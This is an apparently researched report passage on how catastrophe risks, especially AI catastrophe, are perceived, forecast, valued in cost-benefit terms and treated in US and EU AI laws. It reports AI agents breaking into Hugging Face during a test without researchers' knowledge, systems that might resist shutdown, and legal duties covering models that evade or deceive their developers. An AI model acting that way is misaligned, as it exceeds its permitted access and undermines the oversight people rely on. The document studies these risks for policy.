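People who respond weakly to the number of deaths should be less averse to catastrophes. If 100 deaths seem only twice as bad as one, a 1% chance of losing 100 people will seem much less bad than one certain death, although the expected toll is the same. Most surveys that test directly for catastrophe aversion have not found it.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, studied the question for London Underground, where a single fire or collision can kill dozens. They found that people valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more highly than preventing one on the roads. The premium came from the circumstances, such as how little control passengers have, rather than from the size of possible accidents. This fits the earlier suggestion that people object to lacking control over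 a danger more than to a large death toll as such.

In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) asked lay people and hazard experts to evaluate risks that could kill between 1 and 100 people. Neither group gave extra weight to the rarer, larger accidents. Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

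These findings weaken one argument for steep limits such as the Dutch line on industrial accidents, an argument based on the public's supposed dislike of large death tolls. But they don't show that people want officials to count every death equally, because someone who barely notices the difference between 50 deaths and 100 will also show no catastrophe aversion. The two attitudes are hard to tell apart when people choose between accidents. It also isn't safe to extend results from accidents that kill up to 100 people to a pandemic that kills 600,000.

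### Whether people can read a risk matrix

Even people who care about numbers may misread them. The British register's grid labels likelihoods 1 to 5, as if they rose by equal amounts, but each step is a fivefold increase. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments at Cambridge that tested how well members of the British public understood such a grid. The samples were matched to the population by age and sex.

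In the first study, 1,426 people saw two hypothetical flood risks, either in a paragraph of text or on one of three grids. One grid had ordinary rectangular cells, another had square cells, and the third had cells that grew larger towards the top right, where the risks are greatest. Participants did well on simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, but badly on 18 harder ones, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a risk more.

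The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the ordinary grid, 7.2 with square cells, 7.8 with growing cells and 7.2 with text. Only the scores with growing cells were significantly higher than those with text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw the usual 1 to 5, and the others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each level was five times the one before. The explanation of the levels appeared either in a separate key or beside the levels.

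| Average score out of 18 | Ordinary grid | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–5, separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Labels 1–5, explained in place | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Labels 1–625, separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Labels 1–625, explained in place | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The new labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read off the new scale, but the improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The shape of the cells made little difference. With the new labels explained in place, people scored only 0.2 points more with growing cells than with ordinary ones, and they did almost as well with a plain paragraph that had the new labels and a key as with the best grid.

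*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet about this work by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that people answered 7 out of 18 questions correctly with the standard grid and 11 out of 18 with the redesigned one. It also notes that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used the new shape. But the improvement came almost entirely from the labels, so a government that adopts the shape and keeps the numbers 1 to 5, as the register still does for its scores, should expect little of it. Even with the best version, people got nearly two in five questions wrong.

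Professionals may do better. Participants who already knew risk matrices scored comparatively well with the ordinary grid, and the first experiment found no effect of format among them, though it included too few of them for a firm conclusion. However, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred to spend money on moving a risk from one colour of cell to another, and that the most numerate participants were the most likely to do so. They recommend leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform.

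The first experiment also gives a small hint of catastrophe aversion. Participants chose three times between moving a flood risk down one level of likelihood and moving it down one level of impact, at the same cost. They chose lower impact about 55% of the time. If both steps are fivefold, the two options cut expected loss equally, so preferring the smaller disaster to the rarer one shows mild catastrophe aversion. But the impact scale used words such as "significant" and "catastrophic" instead of death tolls, and some participants may not have realised that the two steps were the same size.

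### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him that the last 1% of deaths would matter far more than the first 99%. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that prediction with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, or the one between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

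In one experiment, five groups of just over 200 people each saw a different version of the comparison.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Humans die, no further information | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| Humans become sterile but nobody is killed | 47% |
| Humans die, with a reminder that survivors would recover but extinction is permanent | 40% |
| Humans die, and survivors would go on to a far better future | 77% |

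So Parfit was right about most people. The zebra and sterilisation versions suggest that this is because people pay more attention to what is lost for ever when they don't have to picture billions of humans dying. In the ordinary version they focus on the immediate deaths instead, and the 80% catastrophe already includes most of those.

The results from the last two versions mean different things. The reminder mostly points out something the question already implied, so the rise from 23% to 40% suggests that some people hadn't thought about it. The promise of a far better future adds a new assumption. People who change their answer because of it are responding sensibly to a larger loss, and their original answer need not have been a mistake. Even with the reminder, 60% didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Some of them may believe, as some philosophers do, that people who would never exist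 lose nothing, and others may doubt that humanity's future would be good.

### Warnings about AI and concern for its present harms

Some critics think that talk of human extinction from AI distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, ranking a rare catastrophe near the top would have a drawback that no calculation of expected loss includes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

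The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. At least over the length of a survey, worrying about one danger doesn't reduce worry about another. In every case, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms.

A participant can rate both kinds of harm as very serious, but a regulator with limited money and ten inspectors has to divide them between the two. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than years of news coverage or lobbying. The experiments are good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make the public indifferent to present harms, but they don't show whether such warnings change what governments fund.

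### What preferences can settle

These studies help officials who ask what the public wants to distinguish people's mistakes from their values. Questions about a risk matrix have correct answers, and people who misread the scale would presumably want to know. A ranking based on their misreading would not reflect their wishes.

The bird survey is less clear because each shopper saw only one of the three numbers, so nobody contradicted themselves. When the same person values several amounts, the answers nearly always differ. Critics reply that people adjust their answers to look consistent, but that doesn't fully explain a survey Carson describes about California's Mono Lake. People valued the first two rises in water level highly and the third much less, because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. This is a reason to show people risks side by side, with the death tolls and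 probabilities written out, before using their answers to guide policy.

If people keep a preference after making such a comparison, governments have some reason to follow it when spending public money. For example, if passengers who understand the figures would still pay half as much again to prevent a death on the Underground, a transport authority that spends their fares has a reason to respect that preference. It is less clear why a preference should determine how bad a disaster is for the people it kills. A majority might study the figures and still feel that 600,000 deaths are only twice as bad as 6,000, but each of the additional 594,000 people would lose as much as each of the first 6,000.

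## How likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be, and what preventing it would be worth

The historical record gives a rough yearly chance of a pandemic, but no AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so estimates of that risk rest on judgment. Researchers have collected thousands of these judgments, ranging from zero to near certainty. Some of the spread is real disagreement, and some comes from asking people different questions.

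### The newest estimates

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

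| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some of the experts found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. A list of risks could therefore count the same deaths twice, for example under both AI and pandemics if terrorists used AI to design a virus.

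The panel's experts may be underestimating the speed of AI progress, which gives some reason to take the rapid scenario seriously. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. This comparison doesn't test the experts' forecasts of deaths.

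AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

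This 10% isn't comparable with the 10% in the table. AI Impacts would count a future in which people permanently lost control but nobody died, but not a disaster that killed a billion people and from which the rest could recover. The main version of its question also has no deadline. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it assigns versions of the question at random, including one limited to the next hundred years, to check whether the wording matters. In 2023, the median for each of the three versions was either 5% or 10%.

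Only about one in ten of the researchers replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. In the extreme case that none of the others would have given a chance of 10% or more, the share who did would fall from 51% to about 5%. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

The respondents did not rank their concerns by expected loss. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. A person can consistently worry more about misinformation while assigning a larger expected loss to a catastrophe, since misinformation is almost certain and may arrive long before a catastrophe.

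Other polls have smaller samples or looser definitions. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Those chances are far higher than the 0.08–1% in the table, but the study defined catastrophe more loosely, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a common American figure, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's threshold for deaths.

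### A disagreement that began before ChatGPT

The best-known earlier figures come from a tournament held from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

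The groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading danger. About 42% of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Involvement in the movement could have made the experts too worried, or people who already knew the arguments about AI's dangers may have been drawn to both the movement and the field.

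To find out why people disagreed so much, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together, in April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. But over the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates for severe harm from AI, including extinction or a very large fall in population, were 30% and 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon very powerful AI would arrive and how quickly society could adapt. The 2026 figures fit this explanation, because the slow and rapid scenarios give 2% and 10% by 2100, close to the two groups' answers in 2022.

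### From a probability to deaths a year

A probability of extinction can be put on the same scale as the pandemic and the mild illness. With 8.2 billion people alive and about 75 years left until 2100, the AI experts' 3% becomes

0.03 × 8.2 billion ÷ 75 ≈ 3.3 million expected deaths a year.

For the 2026 forecasts, the table uses the smallest toll that counts as a catastrophe, 820 million, so the true averages would be higher.

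| Forecast | Chance by 2100 | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, extinction (2022) | 3% | 3.3 million |
| Superforecasters, extinction (2022) | 0.38% | 0.4 million |
| Experts, over 10% die, slow progress (2026) | 2% | At least 0.2 million |
| Experts, over 10% die, rapid progress (2026) | 10% | At least 1.1 million |

The superforecasters' figure falls inside the World Health Organization's range for seasonal influenza deaths, and the AI experts' figure is five to eleven times the influenza toll. But influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people every year, whereas the AI experts' forecast implies a 97% chance of no deaths from AI-caused extinction, and the superforecasters' a 99.6% chance. If extinction did happen, it would kill everyone within a short time, and nobody could make up for it the following year.

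Averaging over the rest of the century also doesn't show when the danger comes. With rapid progress, a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 amounts to at least 1.8 million expected deaths a year from mid-2026 until then, compared with the century's average of 1.1 million.

A median is also the wrong input for an expected loss if the forecasters with extreme estimates might be right. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 30%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean, which weights each forecaster equally, is about 3.1%, or 31 times as high. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean was nearly double the median. However, a single careless answer can dominate a mean. There is no neutral way to choose between the two, and the choice can affect the estimate as much as any evidence about AI.

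### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such figures at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there are no comparable past events or theory for extinction by AI. Forecasts therefore rest on people's judgment, and a good record of predicting elections or prices doesn't show skill at predicting something so rare.

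A decade without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence about which forecast of the risk is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a decade and another puts it at 0.01%. The first gives a decade without one a 99% chance and the second gives it 99.99%, so such a decade favours the second forecaster by only 1.01 to one. It would take about 2,300 years without a catastrophe to favour the second by ten to one.

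Wording can also change the answers greatly. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Among the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even excluding those who answered zero. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless".

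AI models agree with each other much more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on 241 models, whose median estimate was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak support for the number because the estimates aren't independent. The models learned from much of the same text, including articles that quote researchers' estimates.

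In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* with a new introduction. They say that they don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the restriction, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't justify it. They compare the forecasts with a claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without evidence.

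Critics reply that if the estimates are worthless, they give no reason to think the danger is small, and a government that does nothing is still acting as if it were. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unreliable estimate as zero, but it doesn't justify expensive measures, because the same argument would apply to the aliens. The comparison with aliens is too harsh, however, since AI systems exist, are improving quickly and have already done things their developers tried to prevent. Officials can assess that evidence without relying on anyone's probability estimate.

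### What incidents reveal

Frequent harms from AI leave records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, includes cases such as deepfakes and faulty face recognition. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. These records help identify which kinds of harm recur, but they are poor for estimating how common those harms are. A single entry may concern one fake video or a faulty system that officials used on thousands of people. And if AI use doubled in a year, a 56% rise in incidents would mean fewer incidents per use.

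The break-ins disclosed in 2026 are a different kind of evidence. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, OpenAI revealed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, at about 700.

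This incident would carry no weight in a count of deaths, but it bears on one step in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires three steps: agents act against their developers' wishes (a 50% chance), people fail to stop them (10%) and the agents are able to kill on a vast scale (20%). The overall probability is then 1%. If the break-in made the first step certain, the overall probability would rise to 2%. It could rise further if the incident also showed that people are worse at containing agents than expected. However, hacking a company is weak evidence of the ability to kill on a vast scale.

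A smaller disaster seems much more likely. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

Comparing the two sets of forecasts shows why ordinary incidents are a poor guide to the most extreme disasters. A catastrophe that killed 820 million people would be about 16 million times as deadly as one that killed 50. If AI disasters followed the power law that Marani and colleagues fitted to the intensity of epidemics, with an exponent of 0.71, the larger disaster would be about 130,000 times as rare. A 62% chance of the smaller disaster would then imply a chance of roughly 1 in 140,000 for the larger one. The experts gave 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. They evidently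 expect extinction to come about in a different way from a software failure, for example through systems that can resist being switched off, and a list of software failures can neither confirm nor refute that.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is more hopeful about learning from small losses. He describes a new project in which AI forecasters predict AI-caused disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters within a few years. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record on billion-pound losses would be some reason to trust the forecasters, but they could still be badly wrong about a danger with a different cause.

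### What removing a 1% risk is worth

Governments often decide how much to spend on safety by using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

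This is more than a year's income for the average American. People could not pay at that rate to avoid every danger they face, so the figure is less reliable for a 1% risk than for the tiny risks it was derived from.

The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, as many experts believe, spending on a similar scale might be worthwhile, but only if it reduces the risk enough to justify the money.

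A simplified version of his model shows how the two fit together. Let x be the spending per person, L the value of a life and δ(x) the risk of death that remains after the spending. The best policy makes the total cost, x + L × δ(x), as small as possible. At that point, the last dollar reduces the risk by exactly a dollar's worth. If a 1% rise in spending would cut the remaining risk by ε%, this condition becomes

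x = ε × δ × L.

The table uses a life worth $10 million, a ten-year period and an income of $85,000 a year.

| Remaining risk over ten years | Cut in the risk from 1% more spending | Best spending per person each year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | $10,000 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.1% | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | $100 | 0.12% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | $50 | 0.06% |

The last row roughly matches the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 if that risk is spread evenly over the decades. Jones's full model also accounts for people feeling the loss of each dollar more as they have fewer left, which reduces the largest figures. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In some of his simulations, though, the best amount is zero, because the risk is too low or the spending achieves too little.

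Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They argue that a democratic government should not base its policy on the vast value of future generations, because doing so could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today that voters would reject. In their view, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only present citizens already supports spending much more than governments now do. They propose measures that they estimate would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

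For 340 million Americans, that cut would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. The cost is about $1.2 million per death prevented, far below $10 million, so the programme's benefits would exceed its cost even if it achieved only an eighth of the predicted cut. Whether a cut of 0.1 percentage points is possible depends on the size of the risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100, or about 0.13% a decade. On that forecast, the programme would have to remove three-quarters of the decade's extinction risk, which is hard to believe. If the risk were 2% a decade, the programme would have to remove only a twentieth of it.

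Cost-benefit analysis can also work without a trusted probability, by calculating how high the probability would have to be for a programme to be worthwhile. An American programme that cost $10 billion a year and removed a tenth of that year's risk of extinction would be worthwhile if the yearly risk were above 1 in 34,000. It would therefore be worthwhile on the superforecasters' estimate for AI, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, but not on the 2023 sceptics' estimate, which averages about 1 in 62,500. If the programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1 in 3,400, and the programme would not be worthwhile on either estimate.

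This calculation answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because officials no longer have to choose a single forecast. But nobody has measured how much of the risk such a programme would remove, and the guess used for that amount affects the answer as much as the probability does.

These sums cover spending on safety, but slowing AI down would also delay any benefits it brings. Some people who value AI for strategic reasons still worry about its risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security experts, and a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

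### Several catastrophes at once

A government that separately assessed programmes to avert AI catastrophe, pandemics and nuclear war might find each one worthwhile and still be wrong to pay for them all. Martin and Pindyck show why in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). In their basic model, each catastrophe permanently destroys part of everyone's consumption, and averting it costs a permanent share of consumption. Each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. Averting one catastrophe also leaves people richer in the future, so the losses from the others would be easier to bear and people would pay less to avoid them.

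For a standard degree of aversion to being poor, their rule gives a score to each set of catastrophes that could be averted. Let wᵢ be the share of consumption people would give up to avert catastrophe i if it were the only one they could avert, and τᵢ the share that averting it costs. The rule adds 1 to the sum of wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) over the set, then multiplies the result by (1 − τᵢ) for each catastrophe in the set. The set with the highest score is best, and a score of 1.05 is as good as a permanent 5% rise in consumption.

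Suppose there are five such catastrophes, each with w = 20% and τ = 15%. Each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. The scores are:

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.063 |
| 2 | 1.084 |
| 3 | 1.075 |
| 4 | 1.044 |
| 5 | 0.998 |

The government should therefore avert two of the five. Averting all five would leave people slightly worse off than doing nothing, although each programme looks worthwhile on its own. In the model, people would give up about 56% of their consumption to be rid of all five, whereas the separate valuations add up to 100%.

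The effect matters here because the costs are so large. If five programmes each cost 0.1% of national income, paying for one would hardly change what people could afford for the next. But at $100,000 per person for each 1% risk of death, the separate sums soon add up to more than anyone could pay, so officials should compare large programmes together.

### How an easier problem can come first

Charities that compare causes often use importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability is how much of it extra money would solve, and neglectedness is how little money it already receives. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a version in which the three multiply:

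good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more money) × (% more money per extra dollar).

The middle units cancel, so the result is the good that another dollar would do. The table compares extinction from AI, using the superforecasters' 400,000 expected deaths a year, with an invented medical software fault that kills 2,000 people a year. The spending and tractability figures are also invented.

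| | Extinction from AI | Faulty medical software |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 4,000 | 20 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more money | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Present spending a year | $200 million | $20 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Lives saved by an extra $1 million | 20 | 50 |

The extinction risk is 200 times as important, but the next million dollars would save more lives if spent on the software. The money would save equally many lives either way if 1% more funding solved 0.025% of the extinction problem. That threshold also depends on the number of people affected, and would fall to 0.0125% if twice as many lives were at stake.

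Engineers can fix the software and see whether deaths fall, but nobody will be able to count the extinctions that safety research prevented. That uncertainty doesn't necessarily put the software first. If the research were equally likely to achieve nothing or to solve 0.1% of the problem for each 1% more money, the average would be 0.05%, and the extinction risk would come first. But some safety measures might make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of restrictions on AI development. If the worse outcome were adding 0.06% to the problem, the average would fall to 0.02% and the software would come first again.

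The same measure can also reduce both kinds of harm. Better barriers around AI agents would prevent ordinary break-ins and block one possible route to a catastrophe, and a fair comparison should count both benefits. If the break-ins alone would cost more than the barriers, officials can pay for the barriers without first agreeing on the chance of extinction.

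## How AI laws and company policies use the number of people harmed

Lawmakers have to decide which dangers AI companies must plan for, even though people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. California, New York and Illinois define those dangers partly by the number of victims. In all three states, a risk is "catastrophic" if an AI model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The European Union sets no such minimum, and some AI companies have used a much higher one.

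### Fifty people in one incident

The wording comes from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. The law covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

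- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large number of victims is therefore not enough to meet the definition. If a model gave hospitals the wrong dose for a drug and 200 patients died, the definition would probably not cover the case, because an honest error is none of the three. The definition also excludes dangers from information that people could easily find elsewhere, however many people might misuse it.

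Above the threshold, the number of people harmed makes no difference. A risk of 51 serious injuries and a risk of human extinction both count as "catastrophic", much as an accident that kills 1,001 people is in the same top band of Britain's risk register as a pandemic. This matters less in a law that only determines which risks a company must address, but it doesn't help the company decide which of them to address first.

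The two thresholds also imply an exchange rate between people and money. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 had the same $1 billion threshold but required more than 100 people. That implied $10 million each, the figure American officials commonly use for preventing one death. The lawmakers may not have intended to double the implied value, and because the count mixes deaths with injuries, the result isn't a value for a death alone.

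Only the words "foreseeable and material" address likelihood, and they set no numerical threshold. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a billion deaths, and another has a one-in-ten chance each year of contributing to 51. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year for the first and about five for the second. A company could dismiss the first risk as too improbable to be material, yet still have to plan for the second.

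### What the threshold triggers

Which companies the laws cover depends on computing power and, for the heaviest duties, on annual revenue above $500 million, not on the number of potential victims. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own thresholds, and the law sets no maximum level of risk.

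New York originally went further. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then amendments in March 2026 that replaced most of it with California's approach. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The table compares the New York State Senate's original text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its amended text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

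| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| All in a single incident | Not required | Required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Forbidden | No equivalent ban |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $30 million | $3 million |

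The amended law imposes weaker duties and smaller fines on companies, though its lower threshold for the number of victims makes it look stricter. The ban on unreasonable risk was the only part that limited the danger itself, although courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable. A later bill in the New York State Senate would partly restore that limit by requiring regulators to set, by July 2028, minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

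Illinois uses the same definition and adds a yearly independent audit. Under the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors report on whether a company has substantially complied with its duties and on the quality of its internal controls. They don't have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company that keeps good records could pass even if its model is dangerous.

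Only California's law is fully in force, having taken effect in January 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. All three laws could face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

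### Reports that don't require 50 victims

The same laws set a much lower threshold for reporting "critical safety incidents". Developers must report losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if even one person is injured as a result. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

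Using two thresholds is sensible, because waiting for 51 victims before requiring a report would waste the warning that a smaller failure can give. But the lower threshold still misses some warnings. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the laws would require a report only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the laws describe. New York's original text would have covered the break-in more easily, because it required a report whenever a model acted on its own, without a user asking it to, in a way that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

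### The European Union counts the people a model reaches

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely. The definition doesn't specify a minimum number of victims or a probability.

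The number of people affected matters more when officials decide what to regulate. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also add to the list of "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, after weighing factors including how intense the harm could be and whether it could affect many people.

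These criteria count the people a model could affect, whereas the American threshold counts casualties. A company can look up its number of users, but it can only guess how many people its model might kill. The number of users also indicates fairly well how widely a fault shared by every copy of a model would spread, but it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes because a biology model with 50 users could help one of them start a pandemic.

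The rules for these models have applied since August 2025. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, which include the death of a single person. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It lists four risks that companies should always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must define risk levels by what a model can do and may add estimates of the risk itself.

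### Why companies test capabilities

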